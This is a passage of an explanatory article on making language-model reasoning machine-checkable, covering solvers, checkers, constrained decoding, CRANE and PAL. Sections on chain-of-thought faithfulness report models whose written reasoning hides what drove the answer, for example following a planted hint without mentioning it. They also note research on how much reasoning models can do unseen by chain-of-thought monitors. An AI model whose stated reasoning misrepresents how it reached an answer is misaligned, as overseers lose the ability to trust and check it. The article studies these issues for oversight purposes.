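# Programs, formal notations and tools that make language-model reasoning checkable

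## Why written reasoning is hard to check and what a formal notation changes

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It usually explains its answers in ordinary prose, which a person can read and judge but software cannot directly test for mistakes. Researchers have therefore built systems in which the model states some or all of its reasoning in a notation that other software can process, such as a programming language or formal logic. That software finds certain mistakes without any knowledge of the subject, but it usually misses errors in the translation from prose into the notation.

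### How a model writes out its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No part of this loop tests whether a new sentence is true or follows from the sentences before it.

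A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can use the steps it has written as scratch paper. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, trace the idea to around 2022, when researchers noticed that asking a model to think out loud could raise its accuracy on maths from around 20% to over 80%. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this training rewards the final answer and shapes the chain only through its contribution to that answer.

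In their survey of the field, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, write a piece of reasoning as a sequence of steps z₁, z₂, …, zₙ. Each step is a function of the problem Q, the background knowledge K and the steps before it:

zᵢ = gᵢ(Q, K, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

The last step, zₙ, is the answer. A language model only approximates the functions g, so any step may contain an error, and every later step takes that error as input. Many tests of models only compare zₙ with an answer key, which is easy, but a correct zₙ is weak evidence that the steps are correct.

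### Right answers from wrong steps, and steps that do no work

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and sorts the errors that still led a small model to correct answers into six kinds. In one kind, the model tested a rule on a few numbers and then treated it as true for all of them. In another, the "miracle step" of the title, a muddled derivation broke off and the correct expression followed without justification. Larger models from 2025 also made such errors. On 32 questions where the small model had made them, the paper reports flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. Because the selection favoured questions prone to these errors, the results don't show how often they occur on ordinary questions.

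Miracle steps also raise doubts about where the answer came from. When Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems where it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of lucky error. The model may well have remembered the answer and written the derivation to fit, in which case checking the derivation doesn't check how the model got the answer.

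Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a chain of reasoning can be fluent and internally consistent yet have no causal connection to the final answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and the failure as a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. For example, if someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt, the model may change its answer to match the hint, while the chain stays nearly the same and never mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) objects that most experiments of this kind grade a whole response and leave open which individual steps mattered.

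In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered a single step in a correct chain of reasoning, cut the text off there and made the model continue. With a small model, Gemma-2-9B, changing a number in that step led to a wrong final answer in only 3.9% of cases for school maths problems, but in 64.5% for harder, multistep arithmetic. The chain therefore seems to matter most when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Experiments on much larger models suggest the same. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before it could be inferred from the text, especially on easy recall questions.

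Models are becoming able to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better base models and some architecture changes improve the reasoning models can do without a written chain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes that companies track this ability as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it.

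### Intermediate representations and their checkers

An intermediate representation is a restricted form, such as a program or a set of formulas, that comes between the question and the answer and that a machine can process. Researchers call a model's translation of ordinary language into formal notation autoformalisation. A checker is anything that tests the representation. Formal notation makes reasoning easier to check because its rules are fixed in advance. They give each formula a single meaning, while a sentence may have several, and they determine which conclusions follow from which premises.

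The weakest checker is a parser, which decides whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar. It catches a missing bracket but doesn't check what the symbols are for, so it accepts a well-formed request to the wrong database. Early tests of models that call outside tools worked near this level, checking for valid syntax and valid arguments. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how later tests measured success at the whole task.

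An interpreter runs a program and returns a value or an error, which establishes the program's result on that input, including all the arithmetic. The program may still be the wrong one for the problem, and one run does not prove what it will do on other inputs.

An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes a set of logical formulas, which may involve numbers and other types, and checks whether they can all be true together. It can cover infinitely many cases at once, while an interpreter handles one case per run. The solver returns "satisfiable", usually with example values, or "unsatisfiable". It may also return "unknown", because for some classes of formula no procedure always finds the answer, and for others the search takes too long.

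Proof assistants such as Lean can express most of mathematics. Lean's small core program accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed rules. A person or a model still has to find the proof and write it out in detail. A rejected proof does not show that the theorem is false, because another attempt may succeed.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades or accepts a text, falls outside this scale. It can read prose and assess matters that the other checkers cannot express, such as whether a paraphrase is fair. Stronger models may judge better, but the verdict is still generated text and carries no formal guarantee. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prints a typical instruction to a judge: go through the solution step by step, find the earliest flawed step, and mark the reasoning as flawed even if the final answer is correct. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models good at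 solving problems often failed to locate the first error in a student's solution. Verdicts can also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. When Jia and Mu gave a judge four versions of its instructions, the share of continuations that it classed as silently ignoring the altered step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

### Entailment and proof by refutation

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Take three lines:

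1. Every invoice over £500 needs a signature.
2. Invoice 17 is for £620.
3. Invoice 17 needs a signature.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. A solver cannot inspect every possible situation, so it searches for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It keeps lines 1 and 2, replaces line 3 with its negation, "Invoice 17 does not need a signature", and tests whether all three can be true together. They cannot, because line 1 requires a signature on any invoice over £500, 620 is more than 500, and the negated conclusion contradicts that requirement. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no counterexample exists and so the premises entail the conclusion. Logicians call this proof by refutation. In symbols, P₁, …, Pₙ entail C exactly when P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means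 "not".

If the amount is changed to £480, the solver returns "satisfiable" with a counterexample, an invoice for £480 that needs no signature. The conclusion could still be true, because another rule might require a signature. To check whether the premises contradict the conclusion, the solver has to test them together with the conclusion itself. It should also test the premises alone. If they contradict one another, no situation makes them all true, so no counterexample can exist and they entail every conclusion.

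### Four questions to ask of any method

- Is the output well formed?
- Does each step follow?
- Does the formal version match the original text?
- Did the checked object produce the answer?

A match between the formal version and what the text meant goes by the name of translation fidelity. A short word problem shows how far apart the four can be. A cinema ticket costs £8, and groups of more than five people get £10 off the bill. How much does a group of five pay? In prose, a sound chain of thought would run: five tickets at £8 come to £40; five is not more than five, so there is no discount, and the group pays £40. Suppose that a model writes this program instead:

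```
people = 5
bill = 8 * people
if people >= 5:
    bill = bill - 10
print(bill)
```

The parser accepts it. The interpreter executes every line faithfully and prints 30. The mistake is in the condition, where `>=` means "at least five" and the text has "more than five". In logic, the same misreading gives these premises, with an arrow for "if … then":

```
people = 5
people ≥ 5 → bill = 8 × people − 10
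people < 5 → bill = 8 × people
```

The formula "bill = 20" is well formed but does not follow from the premises, because the premises and "bill ≠ 20" can all be true together. "bill = 30" does follow, since a solver given the premises and "bill ≠ 30" returns "unsatisfiable", but £30 is still the wrong price. For a group of six, the faulty program would have printed the right answer, 38, so checking it against an answer key would not have revealed the fault.

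A solver can't find the misplaced sign because it receives only the formulas, not the text. Comparing the two takes a person, an LLM judge, or a few test cases with known answers. This comparison is harder than checking signs, because ordinary text leaves things out. Here, the problem omits the rule that a group without a discount pays the full price. If a translator corrects the signs but leaves out the last formula, the premises put no limit on what five people pay, so they don't entail "bill = 40", although any reader would accept it.

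If the model writes `>`, the program prints 40, but whether the program produced the system's answer depends on the system around it. In PAL, the model writes Python and an interpreter does the calculation. The printed value is the answer, so the program produced it, just as it would have produced the £30. Even in PAL, a model could write `print(40)` and leave the reasoning out. VeriCoT translates a chain of thought into logic after the model has written it, so the formulas may be flawless even if the model reached the answer by a shortcut that isn't in the chain. An experiment like Jia and Mu's can help test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The experimenter changes the price in the reasoning to £9, makes the model continue from there, and checks whether it still answers £40.

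### Pass rate, precision and recall

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and that a checker accepts some of the answers and rejects the rest. The numbers are invented.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Rejected | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The pass rate is the share of answers that the checker accepts, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 54 of 60, or 90%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, 54 of 72, or 75%. A user who sees only accepted answers gets a wrong answer 10% of the time instead of 28%, but misses 18 correct answers.

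Any one of these numbers can be high even when the checker is poor. A checker that accepts everything has a pass rate and a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the model's accuracy, 72%. If a checker accepts only one answer and that answer is correct, its precision is 100% but its recall is about 1%. A rising pass rate can mean either that the model has improved or that the checker has become more lenient.

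Precision also depends on the questions. On a harder set, where the model gets only 28 of 100 right, the same checker might accept the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before. It would then accept 21 right answers and about 15 wrong ones, and its precision would drop to about 58%. Precision depends, too, on what counts as correct. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right number, 1/4, through an invalid step, so it gets full credit if only final numbers are scored but not if the steps must also be sound. Under the stricter standard, the same checker will have a lower precision whenever it accepts such an answer.

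## Forcing output into a format and what it costs

Constrained decoding enforces a grammar while the model is writing, whereas a parser normally accepts or rejects the finished text. At each step, software blocks every token that would break the grammar, so the model can only continue in ways that keep the output well formed. Developers use it mostly for JSON, a notation of named fields and values that most software can read, and for the typed tool calls that agents make. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes models reason worse. The results depend largely on which part of the output the grammar covers and what each experiment holds fixed.

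### From grammar to token mask

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. Software can turn a simple grammar into a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pattern that matches only "Yes." or "No." In the start state, only tokens that begin one of those two strings can follow. After "Yes", only the full stop can follow. Brackets nested to any depth, as in JSON, need a richer kind of grammar, but the procedure is the same.

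1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software looks up which tokens could come next under the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
5. It picks a token from the new distribution, updates the state and repeats.

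In symbols, with P(s) for the model's probability of token s and m(s) equal to 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one:

P_C(s) = P(s) · m(s) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(s′) · m(s′) over all tokens s′

In the cinema problem, five people should pay £40. Suppose the grammar requires a whole number after `{"answer": `, and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "40", 0.20 to "30", 0.20 to "£" and 0.10 to "forty". The mask blocks the last two, which leaves Z = 0.70. The probability of "40" rises to 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71, and that of "30" to about 0.29. Both rise by the same factor because the grammar checks only the format of the answer.

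### What masking does to accuracy

The same arithmetic applies to whole answers. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability 0.60, a well-formed wrong one with probability 0.30, and a malformed one, which the software can't read, with probability 0.10. Masking removes the malformed answers and divides the other two probabilities by 0.90, so the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.667.

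Now suppose that merely asking for JSON in the prompt makes the model reason worse. Before any masking, the probability of the correct answer has dropped to 0.50 and that of the wrong answers has risen to 0.40.

| | Correct | Well formed but wrong | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no mask | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Original prompt, mask | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| JSON prompt, no mask | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
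| JSON prompt, mask | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 |

The prompt caused accuracy to fall from 0.60 in the first row to 0.556 in the last, while the mask improved accuracy. An experiment also needs the third row to separate these effects, because a reader comparing only the first and last rows could attribute the drop to the mask.

The table treats an answer as a single choice, but a real decoder masks one token at a time, without considering how likely each token is to lead to a well-formed output. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and the only well-formed continuation of either is "1". The model writes "1" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Without a mask, A1 has probability 0.45 and B1 has 0.05, so A1 is nine times as likely. With the mask, "1" becomes certain after either letter, so A1 and B1 each have probability 0.50. If A1 is correct, the mask raises its probability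 only from 0.45 to 0.50, whereas preserving the nine-to-one ratio would raise it to 0.90. Methods of "grammar-aligned decoding" try to restore that ratio. Doing so exactly is intractable, and Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, note that the approximations take a lot of computation because they need many samples for each prompt.

### The first measurements and the reply from .txt

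In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free prose with three ways of obtaining structured output. The first was JSON mode, a setting offered by model providers, which the researchers took to be a form of constrained decoding. In the second, they asked for JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt. In the third, the model answered in prose and converted its answer in a second step. The structured outputs had just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and each model received nine wordings of every task.

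The losses on reasoning tasks were large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B fell from 74.7% in prose to 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON layout, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.6% to 49.3%. On Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 56.7% to 1.8% in JSON mode because every response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before working it out. But JSON mode helped with classification. When the task was to choose one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.6% to 84.9%, perhaps because it kept the model to the listed options.

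Some of the reported loss may have come from trouble with the format rather than with the reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in prose and 23.4% in JSON, but 60% of its JSON outputs failed to parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells structured generation and so had a commercial stake in the outcome, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*. He objected that the prompts for prose and for JSON mode were too different to compare. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or describe the fields. Kurt also questioned the scoring, in which Tam's group had used a second language model to extract the answers. On one recorded set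 of prose outputs, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with that model and 61% with a few looser patterns Kurt wrote by hand.

Kurt then re-ran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks a series of swaps. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so its four-point difference is six answers. Kurt's grammar for that task also allowed only answers of four capital letters, which gave the decoder information about the solution as well as the layout.

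In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), the developer Dylan Castillo noticed a further problem with two of Kurt's three tasks, where the "unstructured" prompt also asked for JSON and gave examples in it. That comparison isolates the effect of the mask, like the last two rows of the table above, but it can't show whether asking for JSON does harm. Castillo gave the unstructured condition a plain-text layout and still found no real loss for Llama-3-8B. With GPT-4o-mini, the two styles scored about the same on GSM8K and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, however, prose scored 95.1% and JSON with an enforced layout scored 89.8%. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap widened to 92.7% against 65.9%.

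Kurt was right about the prompts, but his tests were too narrow to show that structure is harmless. Neither side had tested many models to measure the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it.

### A grammar with no room for reasoning

Banerjee and colleagues studied the problem theoretically, asking what a model can compute if the grammar allows only final answers, such as "yes" and "no".

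The result uses circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. The proof has three steps.

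1. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown in 2023 that a circuit of some constant depth C can simulate one step of a language model on an input of length n. The model must have a fixed number of layers, and the precision of its numbers may grow only with the logarithm of n.
2. If the grammar admits only finitely many outputs, one of them is the longest. Call its length N tokens. The model never takes more than N steps, whatever the input.
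3. Stacking N circuits gives a circuit of depth N × C, which is still constant. The mask adds only a multiplication by a fixed list of zeros and ones.

So under such a grammar, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰. That probably excludes graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a car can get from s to t on a map of one-way streets. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input. If constant-depth TC⁰ circuits could solve it, TC⁰ and NL would be the same class, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

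Intermediate steps remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Banerjee's group built a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer". The reasoning part accepts any sequence of symbols that record the machine's steps, and the answer part is the original grammar. The simulation already follows this grammar, so the mask doesn't change it. The model therefore keeps its full computational power, and its final answer is still well formed.

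The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, and it shows that a suitable model exists, not that training will produce one. It covers only finite sets of outputs, so it doesn't apply to JSON objects with a free-text reasoning field, which can be any length. But the counting argument still applies to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on Last Letter. With the answer field first, the model had only a few steps in which to complete the answer, and nothing it wrote afterwards could change it.

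### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

CRANE, the method that Banerjee's group derived from this, switches the grammar on and off. The model is prompted to put every mathematical expression between the markers `<<` and `>>`, and it writes freely outside them. After the model writes `<<`, the decoder masks every token that would break the grammar for expressions, and it stops masking after `>>`. The model can switch between free and constrained writing several times while it reasons.

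The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which variables replace the names and numbers, so the answer is a formula. The solver Z3 checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the correct one. One problem asks for the price of hiring a vehicle with some hours free. When a grammar constrained the output from the first token, the model wrote a well-formed but wrong formula. When the model reasoned freely, its formula was nearly right but had invalid syntax. With CRANE, the formula was correct and well formed.

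In the second test, FOLIO, the model translates 203 short English arguments into first-order logic, a notation for statements about "all" and "some". A logic prover then runs each translation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Task and model | Free reasoning | Grammar throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21 | 13 | 31 |
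| GSM-Symbolic, QwQ-32B | 43 | 38 | 46 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

Across all nine models on GSM-Symbolic, CRANE beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 percentage points and the full grammar by 3 to 18. On FOLIO, the full grammar also beat free reasoning. This is consistent with the theorem because the prover's grammar allows comments, where the model could reason. Syntax was the bigger obstacle on FOLIO. Only 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's free translations compiled, compared with 86% under either CRANE or the full grammar.

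CRANE doesn't guarantee a well-formed answer in practice. The mask starts only if the model writes the opening marker. On GSM-Symbolic, between 88% and 100% of the final expressions parsed. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't expose.

*Thinking Before Constraining* introduces In-Writing, a method that switches once from free to constrained generation. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that would normally end its output. The decoder then applies the grammar instead of stopping, and the model writes its final answer in JSON. This adds 10 to 20 tokens, whereas the two-step method of Tam's group needs a second call to a model. With Tam's prompts, In-Writing raised Llama-3-8B's score from 74.7% to 77.9% on GSM8K and from 27.0% to 39.0% on Shuffled Objects, but lowered it by one point on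 Last Letter.

All of these designs protect the reasoning by leaving it outside the grammar, so the parser checks only the last line and the steps before it remain prose that has not been verified by machine.

### Separating the prompt from the decoder

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) reports the experiment missing from the 2024 dispute. It tests ten models under three conditions: free prose, a prompt that asks for a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX), and the same prompt with the grammar enforced. The reasoning tasks were competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Correct answers counted even if their format was broken, so the scores measure reasoning, not compliance with the format.

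The six open-weight models gave 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 39 of these showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of the 39, asking for the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the format was enforced. On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcing it by a further 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free prose.

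Enforcement caused larger losses in some models than those averages suggest. When the decoder applied the grammar, the mean loss for Olmo3-7B nearly doubled, from 3.5 points to 6.7, while the loss for Nemotron3-Nano shrank slightly. The prompt is the main cause of the loss for open models, but the mask can add to it when it also covers the reasoning.

The study also tested two of the remedies Kurt's reply recommended, describing the layout in the prompt and including worked examples, but neither closed the gap. Its results partly support what Kurt said about scoring. Fixed extraction rules missed many correct answers inside markup, and when an LLM judge compared the maths answers instead, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

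A request for JSON may make a model worse at maths by shortening its written steps, if the model relies on those steps to work out the answer. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free ones, typically by about 160 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often where the length hardly changed, and in over 40% of cases where it changed most. However, the link between length and errors is a correlation, and very long structured outputs were also often wrong.

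An LLM judge also rated essays and reports lower when models had to write them directly in LaTeX, and stripping out the markup before judging made little difference.

By contrast, three closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average with a format than in free prose when the format was not enforced. A fourth, the older GPT-5-nano, lost 5.2 points. Structured output therefore does not always lower scores. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their models for this or whether it came with general improvement.

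GPT-5.4-nano is also the clearest case of harm from the mask itself. Its maths score held up with enforced JSON but fell by 59 points with enforced XML and by 29 with enforced LaTeX. Without enforcement, the same formats lowered its score by less than three points. Under the grammar, the model stopped calculating and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," all of which a parser could accept. On an identical XML prompt, its predecessor scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4-nano's training for structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

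Letting the model reason first recovered most of the loss in the open models. In one version, the model answered in free prose and reformatted the answer in a second call. This improved on the single-call result in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. In the other version, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured output, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11. A scratchpad also raises accuracy in free prose, so the fair comparison is between structured output and free prose when both have one. In that comparison, structured output came within about three points of free prose on MATH-500 for all six models. On the writing tasks, only the second call helped.

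### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, the group behind *In-Writing*, ask in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) when masking can do harm. They sort constraints by what they restrict. A format constraint fixes the layout and lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that the task makes impossible. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it allows only whole numbers from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts the steps that lead to the answer.

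For the first two kinds they prove that masking cannot lower accuracy, under three conditions: the prompt x stays the same, the reasoning trace R stays the same, and the grammar permits the correct answer Y*. Without a mask, the probability of a correct answer is P(Y* | x, R), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With the mask, the decoder divides each of those by the share of probability that the grammar left standing at that step, Z₁, Z₂ and so on up to Z_T:

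P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the product is at most 1 and the fraction can't be smaller than P(Y* | x, R). It is larger if the mask removes any probability along the way to Y*. The rise from 0.60 to 0.667 comes from dividing by a single Z of 0.90. In the example with A1 and B1, the divisor is 0.90 for A1 and 0.10 for B1, so the wrong answer gains much more. The theorem still holds, since A1 rises from 0.45 to 0.50.

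Most of the experiments used the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, and the conclusion still holds. If the unmasked decoder would have written Y*, each token of Y* was the most likely at its step, and it is still the most likely after the mask removes some of the alternatives.

The third condition is easy to break by accident. Many models wrap JSON in a code fence, a line of backticks before and after. If the scoring rules accept fenced JSON but the grammar forbids the backticks, the mask removes answers that would have been marked correct, and the guarantee no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues counted fenced JSON as a failure, which keeps the theorem valid but gives the unmasked models very low scores. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K with unconstrained JSON and 86.7% with the constraints, mainly because software could read only 0.2% of the unconstrained outputs. Lee's group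 gave credit for correct answers in broken formats, so the mask could not raise scores in their tests by repairing the format. This difference in scoring helps to explain why one study found large gains from enforcement and the other found a small loss.

With the same prompts, format and validity constraints together matched or beat unconstrained decoding for every model in the main comparisons. On Last Letter with In-Writing, Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% both without constraints and with only the format constraint, but 71.0% when the grammar also required exactly four letters. In a typical case, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but the model miscopied them as "aaday" in its final answer. With the four-letter constraint, it wrote "aady".

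A validity constraint can also hide a failure. If the reasoning on an AIME problem ends at 1,204, an unconstrained model will probably write 1,204, and the error is obvious because AIME answers are always below 1,000. Under the constraint, the model has to write a number in the valid range, so a reader can no longer spot the error from the size of the answer.

The mask also can't undo the prompt's effect on accuracy. When Llama-3-8B had to reason inside the JSON object, it scored only 2.0% on Last Letter, even with both constraints, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON.

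### Why constraints on the reasoning have no guarantee

At first sight the two theorems conflict. Banerjee's group proved that a grammar can rob a model of the ability to solve a problem, and Nguyen's group proved that a grammar can't lower accuracy. They hold different things fixed. A model's overall accuracy is a sum over all the reasoning traces that it might write:

accuracy = sum over R of P(R | x) × P(Y* | x, R)

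The first factor is the chance of writing a given trace, and the second is the chance of a correct answer after it. The October theorem concerns only the second. If the decoder masks only the answer, the first factor doesn't change and the second can't fall, so overall accuracy can't fall. CRANE's theorem is about a grammar that rules out long traces. The October theorem still holds for a model that has to answer at once, but it shows only that masking can't make the immediate answer less accurate. With or without masking, that answer may be far worse than one given after a page of reasoning.

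A grammar that covers the reasoning as well as the answer can lower accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model writes a good trace with probability 0.60 and a bad one otherwise, and answers correctly with probability 0.90 after a good trace and 0.20 after a bad one. Its accuracy is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Constraining only the answer might raise 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.20 to 0.25, for an accuracy of 0.67. If the grammar also forbids a symbol that the good trace needs, so that the model writes that trace only 30% of the time, accuracy drops to 0.285 + 0.175 = 0.46, even though the model is more likely to answer correctly after either kind of trace than it was without the grammar.

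The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for the maths problems excludes the characters `<` and `>` from the text of the reasoning, because XML uses them for its tags. A model therefore cannot write "x > 0" in the usual way. This may be one reason why enforcing XML lowered scores so much. Olmo3.1-32B lost 4.1 points on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for XML and 12.0 when the decoder enforced it.

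A reasoning constraint can also help if it steers the model towards better traces. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. A constraint that excludes every good trace reduces accuracy to zero, and one that admits only good traces with correct answers raises it to 100%. Any real constraint keeps some good traces and some bad ones, so it can raise or lower accuracy. They tested a mild constraint that forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". Across seven models, the change in GSM8K accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On the AIME problems from 2026, three models gained between 1 and 2.5 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6, about two problems in thirty. None of these AIME results is firm, because there were so few problems and scores varied by several points between runs.

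Designing a better constraint would require knowing in advance which lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, and nobody knows that for a hard problem. Researchers therefore can't rely on the October theorem for semi-structured reasoning models, which have to put their steps into a partly fixed form, and need experiments to find out whether that form reduces accuracy.

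## Reasoning written as programs and run by an interpreter

Asking a model to reason in a programming language also constrains it, but lets an interpreter do the calculations. This removes most arithmetic mistakes, though not mistakes in reading the question. On harder mathematics, it can lead a model to search for an answer by computer when the problem requires a proof.

### PAL and large numbers

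In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex a few questions with worked solutions, followed by a new question. The solutions were short Python programs, some with English comments, that left out the final answers. Codex continued the pattern by writing a program for the new question. Python ran the program once, and the system reported the result as the answer.

One GSM8K question says that Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and asks how much money she has left. A program in PAL's style looks like this:

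```
# Olivia starts with 23 dollars
money = 23
# five bagels at 3 dollars each
spent = 5 * 3
# what remains
answer = money - spent
```

The interpreter skips the comments, multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts 15 from 23 and returns 8. The model had to identify the relevant numbers and how to combine them, but it didn't have to do the arithmetic.

Codex solved 65.6% of GSM8K with prose reasoning and 72.0% with PAL. The gap narrowed when each method produced 40 answers per question and took the most common one, with prose reasoning at 78.0% and PAL at 80.4%. Arithmetic is a minor obstacle on GSM8K because about half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao's team therefore built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Prose reasoning dropped to 23.1%, while PAL dropped only to 61.2%.

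If Olivia has $15,687 instead of $23, one line of the program changes and the interpreter subtracts as reliably as before. A model reasoning in prose has to generate every digit of every result itself. Gao and colleagues compared Codex's prose solutions to 25 questions, each with smaller and larger numbers, and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 of them, so the larger numbers had mostly caused errors in the arithmetic, not the plan. One question asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount, and both times Codex reasoned that the customer pays 95% of the price. It correctly wrote $133 for a $140 bag, but for a $3,921,772.07 bag it wrote $3,730,654.07, about $5,000 too much.

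GSM-Hard is somewhat biased towards PAL, because the team used PAL's programs to make most of the answer key. Where a program had solved the original question, they inserted the larger number and ran the program again. They worked out only the last 50 answers by hand. If a program had reached the original answer by luck, the new key would be wrong, and PAL could earn credit for repeating the mistake. A check of 25 programs found no such case. However, some altered questions no longer make sense. In one, a rink with 75 bumper cars has 9,318,738 red ones, and correct arithmetic gives −46,593,607 yellow cars, which an interpreter returns without an error.

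### Running the code matters more than writing it

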